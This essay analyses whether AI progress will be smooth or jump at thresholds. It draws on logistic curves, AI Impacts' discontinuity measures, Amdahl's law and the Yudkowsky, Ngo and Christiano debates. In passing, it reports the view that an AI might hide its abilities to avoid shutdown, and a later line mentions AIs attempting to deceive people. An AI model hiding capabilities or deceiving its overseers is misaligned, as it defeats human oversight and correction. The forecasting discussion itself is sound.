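# Threshold functions, smooth functions and whether AI progress will contain discontinuities

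## What counts as a threshold, a smooth function and a discontinuity

In a threshold function, the output barely changes until the input passes a critical value, then changes greatly over a small further range. For example, the volume of water in an open pan hardly changes between 20 and 99 degrees Celsius, but just past 100 the water turns into steam that takes up more than a thousand times the space. In debates about artificial intelligence, people call a function smooth if small changes in input always bring modest changes in output, so that the recent trend is a fair guide to the next step. Until it breaks, a spring stretches this way as more weight is hung on it.

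Forecasters disagree about whether AI progress will be smooth or have thresholds. If it is smooth, the next models will do somewhat more than the present ones, and people can use the trend to prepare. If there are thresholds, a model only slightly larger or better trained than the last might do far more than people would expect from the trend. The two terms come from a written exchange in late 2021 between Ngo and Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI risk. Other words in the debate, such as "continuous", "fast" and "jump", are less precise.

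### One formula for both

A single formula, the S-curve or logistic function, can behave either way:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − c)))

Here x is the input, c is the critical point, and k sets how steep the curve is. The notation exp(z) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The output climbs from near 0 to near 1 and equals one half at x = c. With the critical point at 10, three values of k give these outputs, in percent:

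| Steepness k | x = 8 | x = 9 | x = 10 | x = 11 | x = 12 | Change in x that takes the output from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40.1 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 59.9 | 22 |
| 1 | 11.9 | 26.9 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 88.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0.0000002 | 0.005 | 50.0 | 99.995 | nearly 100 | 0.44 |

Suppose a forecaster knows the outputs at 8 and 9 and extends a straight line through them to 11. At k = 0.2, the forecast is 54.8 and the actual output is 55.0. At k = 1, the forecast is about 57 and the actual output is 73. At k = 10, the forecast is practically zero and the actual output is practically 100. Smooth functions and threshold functions therefore differ in degree, and no particular value of k separates them.

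All three curves are continuous in the mathematician's sense, which requires only that one can keep the change in output as small as one likes by taking a small enough step in the input. On the steepest curve a step of 0.004 never moves the output by more than one percentage point. With k at 1,000 the step would have to shrink to 0.00004, and the curve would still be continuous. (It would even be "smooth" in the mathematician's stricter sense, which has to do with derivatives and not with forecasting.)

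A forecaster needs to compare the width of the steep part with the size of the steps that AI developers take. Developers train a model, release it, and then train another, perhaps with several times the computing power. If that takes x from 9 to 11 on the steepest curve, no released model falls in between. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* quotes a remark in which the researcher Katja Grace uses "discontinuity" to mean one system doing much better than a previous system. A sudden improvement partway through the training of a single system matters to Grace only if the finished system is far better than its predecessor.

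### Years of progress at once

AI Impacts, a research group for which Grace has studied the history of technology, defines a discontinuity in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) as abrupt progress far above what one would expect by extending the past trend. It measures a discontinuity's size by how many years early the progress arrived, which gives a common unit for comparing jumps in bridges, bombs and chess programs.

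The group's worked example begins with a trend that stood at 600 units and had been gaining two units a year. Five years later a new development reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years really did go by, so the discontinuity is 95 years:

(800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95

A discontinuity of ten to a hundred years of progress counts as moderate and one of a hundred years or more as large, so this one falls just short of large. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives a real example, the record span of suspension bridges. The record grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat it by more than 500 metres, about 130 years of progress at that pace.

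AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that if nothing happens for a hundred years and then a hundred years' worth of progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero, because the measure subtracts the elapsed time. People alive at the time would surely call this a jump, but it only brings progress to the level expected by that date.

The size of a jump also depends on whether the earlier trend is treated as linear or exponential. In the worked example, two units a year on a base of 600 is growth of a third of a percent. If that percentage had stayed constant, the leap to 800 would equal about 81 years of progress instead of 95. The difference can be much larger. Steamships were crossing the Atlantic in less and less time before aeroplanes arrived, and Korzekwa notes that people at the time could not have told whether the improvement was linear or exponential.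 Later voyages showed that it was linear, and at that pace ships would have needed 500 years to match the first transatlantic flight. A forecaster who had assumed exponential improvement would have been wrong by far less. For this reason, AI Impacts uses the word "robust" only for jumps that a researcher judges to be a clear break from a well-established trend, rather than a stray point in sparse or noisy data.

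When a factory makes the first scooter of a new model, the number of those scooters goes from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats these first steps separately, because every quantity that starts at zero must have one.

### Level, slope and speed

A trend can also speed up without a jump. Suppose that at 600 units the quantity had tripled its pace from two units a year to six, instead of reaching 800 in five years. In the first year it would make three years of progress at the old pace, a discontinuity of two years, which is far below the cut-off. Yet it would reach 800 after about 33 years, rather than the 100 years needed at the old pace. Reaching 800 in five years is a change of level, while tripling the pace is a change of slope, and a measure designed to detect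 one can miss the other.

The slope of land speed records rose from 1.8 miles per hour a year to 164 at about the time the first jet-propelled cars appeared. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years when it compared the records with a single straight line, but it found four, of 12 to 25 years, when it divided the history into several straight stretches. The number of discontinuities therefore depends partly on which trend one uses.

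Recent AI has produced both kinds of change together. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, with other models. It found a one-off rise in performance and a rate of improvement two to three times as fast. Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year on its capability index, a single score derived from many tests, compared with 6 for the others.

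Progress can be fast without being discontinuous. A bacterial population that has doubled every twenty minutes since morning is exactly on trend if it doubles again in the next twenty. The Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is dangerous to ski down even though each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. According to AI Impacts, a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which helps to build better AI still, would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, though it could be much like one from a human point of view.

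### Inputs, capability and effects

Jumps can occur in the inputs to AI (computing power, money, research), in its capabilities, or in its effects on the world. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures each separately. The input is "effective compute", the computation used to train a model multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Capability is the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily perform, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. The measure of effects is gross domestic product. Davidson's model assumes that capabilities improve continuously, and its median simulation takes about three years to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of these tasks to AI that could automate all of them.

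A jump in one measure of AI progress need not produce a jump in another. If a company buys ten times as much computing power overnight, but each tenfold increase adds only a few points to what its models can do, their capability rises by an ordinary amount. Conversely, a translation program might improve steadily for years without changing how a hospital hires interpreters, until its error rate falls below what the hospital will tolerate. Davidson warns that capabilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks elsewhere limit or greatly delay the effect on GDP. So two people can disagree about "jumps in AI" when one is thinking of the laboratory and the other of the economy. A similar difference appears in the 2021 exchange, where Ngo objected to thresholds in AI's *impact*.

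### The choice of metric

Even within one account of discontinuity, whether a jump appears can depend on the metric and the expected trend. The first atomic bombs represented roughly 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate in energy released per kilogram of explosive. AI Impacts could not clearly establish that they improved energy per dollar at all, though the evidence on that is weak. The Royal Navy's largest warships show eleven moderate jumps in tonnage between 1637 and 1876 if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none if one expects hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising.

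With enough freedom to choose the metric, one can find a discontinuity almost anywhere. AI Impacts excluded metrics too contrived to be of interest, such as weekly deliveries of seltzer to Grace's street around the time Grace's household discovered a cheap shop. Even the plausible metrics can be numerous. The cotton gin of 1793 has a dozen, including cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, and injuries to workers. A jump in one of these interests only some people.

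AI progress is usually measured by test scores, which have no natural unit. Unlike a metre, a percentage point doesn't represent the same amount everywhere on the scale. If a fifth of the questions on an exam are about equally hard, a small increase in ability may be enough to raise a score from 40 to 60 percent, while a twenty-point gain elsewhere on the same exam may require a much larger increase.

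Whether an S-curve appears to have a threshold depends on the scale. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are a standard way to stretch out the two ends of a percentage scale. Converting each score p to log-odds turns the middle row of the table, from 11.9 to 88.1 percent, into −2, −1, 0, 1, 2. It turns the bottom row, the near-step, into −20, −10, 0, 10, 20. Both rows are now straight lines with no threshold, though the test answers are the same.

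Thresholds can matter even if they disappear when performance is plotted in log-odds. An employer who needs 95 percent of the invoices right cares about the percentage, not the log-odds. The straight line is also harder to draw in advance than in retrospect, because at x = 8 on the steepest curve, a tester would need nearly 500 million attempts to expect a single success. Yudkowsky makes a related point in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*: progress may look gradual in retrospect, once we know which metric to graph, even if it didn't look gradual at the time.

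### Quarrels over the words

Writers on AI often call the two positions "continuous" and "discontinuous" takeoff, where takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* notes that "continuous" does not have its mathematical meaning here, since a continuous function can model even the most abrupt takeoff.

Some critics go further and say that continuity is irrelevant, because people want to know whether future progress will resemble past progress, and knowing whether a function is continuous isn't enough to answer that. A postal tariff that rises by the same amount with every hundred grams is discontinuous, but anyone who has seen three steps can predict the fourth. The S-curve with k = 10 rises with almost no warning, even though it is continuous. This criticism seems right, so the definition of a smooth function above mentions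 the trend.

An older pair of labels, "slow" and "fast", has caused more confusion. The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that newcomers take "slow" to mean "many years away". A gradual takeoff could well finish sooner than a sudden one, because AI would speed up AI research throughout, not only at the end. The post proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. One commenter replied that these words still conflate several things, including how long the transition lasts, how discontinuous it is and how predictable it is. Another would drop the paired labels and state a starting point, an end point and the number of years between them.

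The question is whether AI progress will contain steps far larger than expected from the trend before them. On the threshold view, it will probably contain large jumps in what AI can do or cause. On the smooth view, it will probably follow trends visible in advance on the measures that matter, even if it is fast.

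## The case for expecting thresholds in AI progress

Yudkowsky's argument for thresholds takes up a few lines of the 2021 chat, which appeared in early 2022 as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on scientific reasoning and pivotal acts*. Ngo had just explained why human evolution no longer persuaded him that AI would take off quickly. After looking into the details, he thought that humans had pulled away from other animals partly because of a sharp shift in culture, and that nothing similar would happen when people train AI. Yudkowsky replied that AI would have advantages of its own, such as the option of simply running more of it. He then made a more general argument, which has four premises:

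1. Complex systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth parts.
2. People picture such a system as one smooth curve only while they do not know its parts.
3. Human history contained a threshold, perhaps communication or culture.
4. The story of AI looks simpler than the human story only because nobody knows it yet.

Yudkowsky concluded that we should expect some strange thresholds in AI's history too, instead of treating the human one as a unique event.

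The argument depends most on the claim that systems often contain thresholds. Without it, the human case is a single example, and not knowing how AI will develop is no reason to expect a jump. But a system can contain thresholds and still behave smoothly as a whole. Every transistor in a computer switches on at a particular voltage, yet the cost of computing fell fairly steadily for decades. AI's history could likewise contain many thresholds too small or too scattered to matter much, whereas the threshold view requires large ones. Ngo replies that humans will fill in whatever AI can't do, which could keep overall progress smooth even if AI's abilities have thresholds. Yudkowsky expects large thresholds mostly because of his picture of science.

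### Science needs all its parts

Later in the conversation, Yudkowsky described science as a mixture of shallow, medium and occasional very deep steps, and compared it to a Lego structure that needs every block. On this view, an AI would produce very little science until it had the last block, and then a great deal.

Suppose a research project has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and an AI gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The project succeeds with probability p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 takes the success rate from 0.1 to 11 percent, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 takes it from 11 to 90. With a hundred steps, an AI that gets each one right 95 percent of the time completes about one project in 170, and an AI that gets each one right 99.9 percent of the time completes nine in ten. A missing ability has an even sharper effect. If the AI is 99 percent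 reliable at nine of the ten steps but can't do the tenth at all, it completes nothing until it learns the tenth, and then it completes 90 percent. (All this assumes that no human steps in to do the tenth.)

Ngo asked whether, on this view, AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, did only a small part of the work of inventing nanotechnology, because it couldn't generate new abstract concepts. Yudkowsky agreed and added that it also had no machinery for using such concepts. He also thought that universities produce huge numbers of papers that rearrange scientific sentences and make little real progress. He admitted that this was his personal model of how science works, and he gave no measurements to support it.

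Ngo offered cars as a counterexample. A car has thousands of parts that each do a specific job, and he doubted that the deep principles of engines were crucial to building the early ones. Yudkowsky answered that steam engines hadn't worked until people had worked out the mathematics of heat. The history supports Ngo's view. Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot founded the theory of heat engines in 1824. They wasted most of their fuel but were still worth building.

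The history of neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, supports Yudkowsky's view better. For a long time, researchers couldn't train networks more than a few layers deep, because the signals that adjust a network during training shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control as they passed through the layers. Even big networks didn't work. By Yudkowsky's account, a new training method in about 2006 got people from perhaps three layers to six and drew attention to the real obstacle, and modern deep learning grew from there. Ngo wasn't convinced, because it seemed to him that neural networks had improved fairly continuously over many decades. Yudkowsky said that a smooth graph drawn afterwards wouldn't impress him unless somebody at the time had used it to predict the right capabilities. Even if he is right that the field had been missing a key method, that method added only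 about three layers at first, and the famous results took several more years.

### One ability that opens many fields

Early arguments for a sudden takeoff often relied on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself and uses the gain to improve itself further. By 2022 some of Yudkowsky's allies thought that AI might become able to do world-changing things before it did much self-improvement, as Soares and Bensinger wrote in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*. A sceptic commenting on their post asked why anyone should then expect thresholds, and whether the whole case rested entirely on comparing chimpanzees with humans.

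One defender of the view argued that science has moments when many things fall into place at once. Starting a new field or inventing a new technology is a change from zero to one, unlike improving an existing one, and each discovery can lead to others. The main reason, though, was that humans didn't have to evolve separate mental modules for biotechnology, astrophysics, economics and topology. One general ability was enough for all of them, and the fields appeared within a few decades or centuries of each other. The defender therefore expected that an AI able to do one science would have the machinery for the rest, and would be extremely surprised by a method that could produce an AI as good as human astrophysicists but not one as good as human biochemists. AI would then cross many thresholds at about the same time, and the total effect could be enormous even if no single threshold mattered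 much.

The argument that going from zero to one is a large jump is weak by itself, because every field has a first paper and it seldom changes much. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues more convincingly that some important abilities are either present or absent. For example, given enough time and memory, a machine either can carry out any possible computation or it can't, and it doesn't take much to build one that can. Sudden insights don't add much to the case for thresholds, because a field with thousands of researchers has them all the time and their effects average out.

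The argument from generality is much stronger, because it gives a reason for thresholds to coincide. If AI crosses a hundred thresholds on different dates, its total ability rises gradually, but if all hundred depend on one underlying ability, the total jumps. However, people had essentially modern brains for tens of thousands of years before they had any of these sciences, so general ability can't have been enough on its own. A few centuries is also very short by evolutionary standards but very long for companies that release new models every few months.

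### The missing piece

According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky thinks that many inventions came from discovering a "secret sauce" rather than from enlarging what already existed. For example, the Wright brothers built the first plane that could fly at all, and they didn't do it by giving the last failed plane four times the wingspan.

The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this idea to current AI. Its page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* answers "Probably". Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to a nuclear chain reaction, where adding a little uranium can turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away. They think humans crossed at least one such threshold, but they don't claim to know what it was. It may have been communication, the grasp of abstract ideas that made communication so valuable, something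 nobody has thought of, or a mixture of abilities that each had to be good enough before the whole worked.

For AI, they suggest the missing piece could be long-term memory, the ability to keep learning, or the ability to build smarter AIs. There could be a dozen candidates. They concede that language and science may not be thresholds for AI even if they were for humans, because AI models have had some knowledge of both from the start.

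They also don't know how far away the critical point is. A model three or four times larger might be enough, since a human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, or it might take a completely new design and a decade of research. Their figures make the first possibility look less likely. They estimate that AI models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using an unofficial figure for GPT-4. That is more than six triplings, and none of them separated AI from its predecessors the way humans separated from other animals, so if size is what matters, the critical point must be at a larger size.

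Yudkowsky and Soares say that their main conclusion, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doesn't depend on thresholds. It requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass us, whether quickly or slowly. They cite thresholds as a reason to act early, because people who wait for AI to become slightly better than humans at everything may have very little time left. So showing that AI progress will be smooth would refute at least part of their case for hurrying, but not their main argument.

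### A new kind of algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work if it resembled the brain, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet. His evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm built from about 100 million repeating units. Its design has to fit in a rather small genome, and people have used it to invent farming, computers and rockets without any change to the design. In his view, large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, lack this core and make up for it with vast amounts of computing power and engineering.

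Byrnes expects that once researchers find the core and get it to do anything impressive, they will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every domain. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario based on LLMs, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. In calendar time, he guesses the gap will be zero to two years. At the low end, a single training run would reach superintelligence. He also thinks one gaming graphics card, or something like it, could train such a system to human level from scratch, with a thousandth of the computation that went into the leading LLM of 2022. None of this requires recursive self-improvement, though that could shorten the period further.

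Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to look unimpressive until late because it would have to learn from scratch, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. LLMs learn by imitating human text, which makes them useful early on but, he thinks, leaves them with a ceiling near existing human knowledge. Anything that could stop the new AI from becoming superhuman would probably also have stopped it from using language or doing serious intellectual work, so most of the obstacles would be gone by the time anyone took notice. Byrnes can't think of a bottleneck that would let such an AI do impressive things yet hold it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he challenges believers in a smooth takeoff to name one.

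A detailed reply under the post suggests that researchers will have an inefficient version of the new algorithm before they have an efficient one, and that they will run it in the enormous data centres built for LLMs, perhaps combined with LLMs. Such a system would be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The critic adds that although one could explain the core of an LLM in about thirty pages, getting from there to current models took many years of work. Even in Go and chess, programs took years to pass through the human range.

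Byrnes has since answered part of this. LLM algorithms do seem to improve through a long series of refinements, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. In a note added to the 2025 post in July 2026, Byrnes calls the usual story about these gains somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he attributes it to LLMs' reliance on data and computing power, which he says a brain-like algorithm wouldn't share. He may be right, but nobody can check until such an algorithm exists, and the critic's point about data centres doesn't depend on it.

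Another objection is that if a much better algorithm existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, though he lists a few, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He adds that many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover, and thinks that a fairly simple core of intelligence could remain undiscovered for the same reason. He also expects people to find it, using LLMs only as research aids, like programming tools.

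### What the view predicts

In all these versions, AI will at some point do far more than its recent trend suggests, and the warning will be short or hard to recognise. Yudkowsky also expected AI to have little effect on GDP before it could bypass the human economy. Until then, he expected companies to build industries in which humans did most of the work and AI did one thing it was good at, and he expected regulation to keep AI out of work such as housebuilding and medicine. Astral Codex Ten's account adds that an AI might hide its abilities if it expected people to shut it down, so measured progress would slow just before a jump.

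The view offers little help in predicting timing. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI in "probably 5 to 25 years", but adds that nobody knows. Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether, between about 2008 and 2015, he had predicted anything AI would be able to do before it reached general human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any such predictions, and didn't think his model was supposed to produce them, except in "a rare flash of predictability".

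He did make some specific predictions. He was pretty sure that GPT-4 wouldn't start writing correct scientific papers, and thought that a larger GPT-5 of the same design mostly wouldn't either. He also expected shallow methods to succeed in mathematics sooner than in nanotechnology. They have, but Ngo also expected them to succeed in mathematics, so this doesn't help to decide between the two.

Critics complain that the view is hard to test. One commented under Soares and Bensinger's post that apparently nothing could contradict it until the end of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who argues that progress will be smooth, ran into the same difficulty when he debated Yudkowsky in 2021. They needed another three months to find a question to bet on. They chose whether AI would soon win the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Yudkowsky thought slightly more likely than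 Christiano did. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compares AI progress to a plateau that has sloped gently for a thousand miles. He argues that even if travellers have met three cliffs along the way, they need quite a bit of evidence to conclude that the biggest cliff lies just out of sight.

Yudkowsky answers that the slope may be the wrong thing to watch. Models have improved fairly steadily at predicting the next word of a standard text, but nobody knows which score corresponds to the ability to invent a superweapon. He says we could mark the jumps on the trend line in advance if we had watched AI develop on a few other planets. Christiano replied that he would happily make gradual predictions about jobs, revenue or any other measure Yudkowsky proposed. This challenge seems fair, and harder to answer than the complaint about next-word scores.

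Soares and Bensinger want critics to ask them for predictions in advance before announcing that the theory has failed. A defender in the discussion preferred to predict how a particular system would do on a particular task. The defender thought language models might stop improving on any given day, and admitted that each day they don't is slight evidence against this view and in favor of people who expect another small step.

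Each on-trend model favours the smooth view only slightly. Suppose the smooth view gives a 98 percent chance that the next major model will be on trend, and the threshold view gives 90 percent. Each on-trend model then multiplies the odds in favour of the smooth view by 98/90, or about 1.09, so ten of them more than double the odds. One large jump would multiply the odds in favour of the threshold view by five, enough to cancel about nineteen on-trend models. But if the threshold view gives 97 percent instead of 90, ten on-trend models shift the odds by only about a tenth. How fast the evidence builds up therefore depends on how likely the threshold view says a jump is at each step, and its defenders didn't estimate that probability in these discussions.

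## The case for expecting smooth AI progress

Christiano could offer predictions about jobs and revenue because his view mostly concerns what will happen before AI becomes extremely powerful. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued roughly as follows:

1. It is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody usually builds the worse version first.
2. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.
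3. Incredibly intelligent AI will therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed.

Christiano thought that technologies had generally followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He set aside the comparison with chimpanzees, which are slightly less capable than humans but have had far less impact. His reason was that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful.

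He used the same reasoning against several possible causes of a jump. Before there is an AI that is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it. And if somebody can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much six months earlier to train a weaker one that could still transform the world, and earning six months of enormous profits from it.

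In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay. Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse version usually comes first, but not that it comes long before or has nearly the same effect. He pointed out that the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, was still an almost critical pile an hour before it went critical, and that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes weren't planes that flew 80 percent slower. He also asked which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

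Not all of these examples support his argument. The Chicago reactor produced about half a watt on its first day, and useful reactors came years later. People could buy books online before Amazon opened, and the company's value comes more from beating its competitors than from a sudden change in what shoppers could do.

His point about feedback is stronger. Suppose each neutron in a reactor leads, on average, to 0.999 neutrons in the next generation. After 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons falls by a factor of about 22,000. If the average is 1.001 instead, the number grows by about the same factor. Likewise, a mediocre self-improving AI might stall while a slightly better one runs away. Christiano answered that before any system could run away in a day, an earlier one would have done so in a month. This holds for neutrons too, since growth at 1.0001 is ten times slower than at 1.001.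 But people will notice the slow stage only if they don't raise the growth factor too quickly.

Christiano also asked why AI should overtake humans when its ability is doubling every ten seconds, and not earlier, when it is doubling every year. Suppose AI contributes one sixty-fourth as much as people to some field, and its contribution doubles every year while theirs stays the same. AI's contribution matches theirs after six years. The combined output rises by 1.5 percent in the first year, 11 percent in the fourth, 33 percent in the sixth and 50 percent in the seventh, so there is plenty of warning. If AI's contribution doubled every week, the same increases would take seven weeks. Christiano guessed that the doubling time at the crossover would be about a year.

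Even so, he thought progress could be fast. Once AI had doubled the speed of AI research as a whole, he thought the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If this pattern continued, all the doublings after the first would fit into a year. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure this, and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be.

### The doubling test

Christiano made his view testable by predicting that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output was growing by 3 or 4 percent a year in 2021, a rate that doubles it in about 20 years. Doubling it in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year.

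For example, if output grows by 10, 15, 20 and then 35 percent, it has doubled in four years, and Christiano's prediction comes true even if output doubles again in the fifth year. If output grows by 4 percent a year until the year in which it doubles, the prediction fails. Both cases end with output doubling in a single year, but in the first, people have already had several years of unusually fast growth to prepare.

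Christiano put the chance of failing the test at about 30 percent, and the chance of the more extreme kind of future that Yudkowsky imagines at 10 to 20 percent. He had meant the test to be one that every period in history would pass, even with the time scale lengthened for slower periods. Another participant pointed out that one set of estimates contained two failures, around the start of agriculture. Christiano conceded the point, though he distrusted the figures.

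Yudkowsky readily predicted that the test would fail. He expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. If he is right, the bet can't be settled in his favor before everyone is dead. Some evidence for Christiano's view could appear earlier. Yudkowsky said that a year of 10 percent growth, clearly due to AI, would look like the beginning of what Christiano had predicted.

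Christiano also described two cases where he would expect a jump. If the world had spent $100 billion on AI research in all of history and then spent a trillion in a single year, his view would become more like Yudkowsky's. He also thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, until one day that changed.

### People fill the gaps

In his chat with Yudkowsky, Ngo's main argument for smooth progress was that people will do whatever AI can't. An AI that can do only nine of a research project's ten steps would then be useful immediately, because a person would do the tenth.

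Suppose a job consists of many equal tasks, and AI does a share p of them 100 times faster than people, who do the rest at their usual speed. If the job used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − p) + p/100, so it gets done faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/100)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. It gives the following results:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Speed with people doing the rest | Speed of AI alone |
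|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 0 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 0 |
| 99% | 50 | 0 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

This would be a threshold function of the most extreme kind if AI worked alone, but when people do the tasks AI can't, the work gets faster with each task AI takes over. A sudden advance that takes AI from 50 to 80 percent of the tasks speeds up the work by a factor of only 2.4, because nearly all the time the job still takes is spent on the tasks left to people.

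The speed of the job still rises steeply at the end. The last ten percentage points of tasks multiply it by 11, and the very last point doubles it. If AI took over ten points a year, the speed at the end of the final year would be about 20 years ahead of a straight line drawn through the previous year's progress, which is a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. It would be less than three years ahead of an exponential trend. The rise at the end is steeper if AI is faster. An AI 10,000 times as fast as people would make the job 99 times as fast if it did 99 percent of the tasks, and 10,000 times as fast if it did all of them.

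The end could be gentler if the last few tasks are so hard that AI needs many years to learn them, or if AI is hardly faster than people when it first takes over those tasks and speeds up later. We can't use the formula to predict whether either will happen.

It also assumes that people can divide the work into separate tasks, step in anywhere and hand the results back with no overhead. This is often roughly true. AI Impacts gives the example of navigation, which won't suddenly improve when cars drive themselves, because human drivers already use computers to find their way. But a computer can't give a human driver its reaction speed. If self-driving cars are much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to allow on the road, cyclists' safety could jump.

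Yudkowsky agreed with much of Ngo's argument. A similar argument was partly why he already expected AI to have little effect on GDP until it could bypass the human economy, and he inferred that the jump would come at that point. In his later exchange with Christiano, he said that GDP tends to return to its trend after a disturbance, but that an AI able to build its own microscopic machinery would break from the trend with nothing to bring it back.

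This inference, which corresponds to the last row of the table, is sound because people can't fill gaps when there are none left. But Ngo can rule out a large jump there only if AI becomes very powerful while it still has gaps. He argued that narrow AI would be better at research than people of low ability before general AI existed. He thought it would then be surprising for narrow AI to get stuck between them and Einstein, because human brains are all built in much the same way. Yudkowsky thought narrow AI would probably get stuck below the whole human range. He conceded that the range was wider than he used to think, because Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best.

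### Paying to reach a threshold

People who know that a valuable threshold lies ahead will spend money to reach it. AI Impacts argues that this should make progress smoother in the things we care about directly, such as economic value, than in technical measures. Its example is a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel at just over 500 metres a second. If existing guns fire at 100 metres a second, the faster gun is worth developing even if it costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce.

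Say an ordinary gun costs £100 and the first fast ones cost £9,000. The buyer gets a hundred times the usefulness for ninety times the money, so value for money improves by only 11 percent, even though bullet speed has increased fivefold. Value for money then improves as manufacturers find cheaper methods, usually gradually. The atomic bomb fits this pattern, because it brought a jump in energy per kilogram but not clearly in energy per dollar. AI Impacts says that the argument is theoretical and that it doesn't know how well the evidence supports it.

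The argument fails if nobody knows the threshold exists. AI Impacts also mentions boats, which may improve continuously until one can reach the next island. If the islanders can see that island, somebody will build an expensive boat to get there early. If it lies beyond the horizon, nobody will pay extra for the range. Eventually somebody in an ordinarily priced boat will find it, and its whole value will become available at once. A missing ingredient of intelligence that nobody has identified would be like the island beyond the horizon.

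Yudkowsky made a similar objection to Christiano. He used the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a secret, something that people could know but hardly anyone does. If the route to general AI contains a secret, somebody could spend a billion dollars on the right approach before anyone else has spent a hundred million. He thought technology often advances this way. The Wright brothers and the builders of the first nuclear reactor worked at the edge of large fields that were spending their money on other things. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, came from a team of about 15 while other companies were investing billions in other kinds of software.

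Not everyone spends money when the payoff is obvious. Yudkowsky pointed out that rich countries weren't rushing to build more vaccine factories during the Covid pandemic once they had most of the doses they needed.

Christiano agreed that neglected fields are easier to improve quickly. He thought jumps like AlphaGo's happen when a problem passes from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and that even these amount to only a few years of progress. He expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars, by which time few promising approaches would be neglected. He also asked why products worth $100 billion a year don't appear suddenly if powerful prototypes can. Yudkowsky attributed this mostly to regulation.

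The strength of this argument depends on how broadly one defines the field. In 1903 many people were working on flight if one counts balloons and airships, but few were working on heavier-than-air machines. Heavy spending also doesn't guarantee close competition. In the same conversation, Christiano estimated that Nvidia sold its AI chips at a tenfold markup and predicted that rivals would erode its lead, but Nvidia went on to become the most valuable company in the world.

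### Cliffs and steep slopes

A very steep rise in AI capability can look like a discontinuity from a distance. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes true discontinuities, which have no intermediate stages, from rises that are merely steep. A steep rise still passes through intermediate systems, such as an AI that can reason about many subjects but plans badly, or one that tries to deceive people but isn't very good at it.

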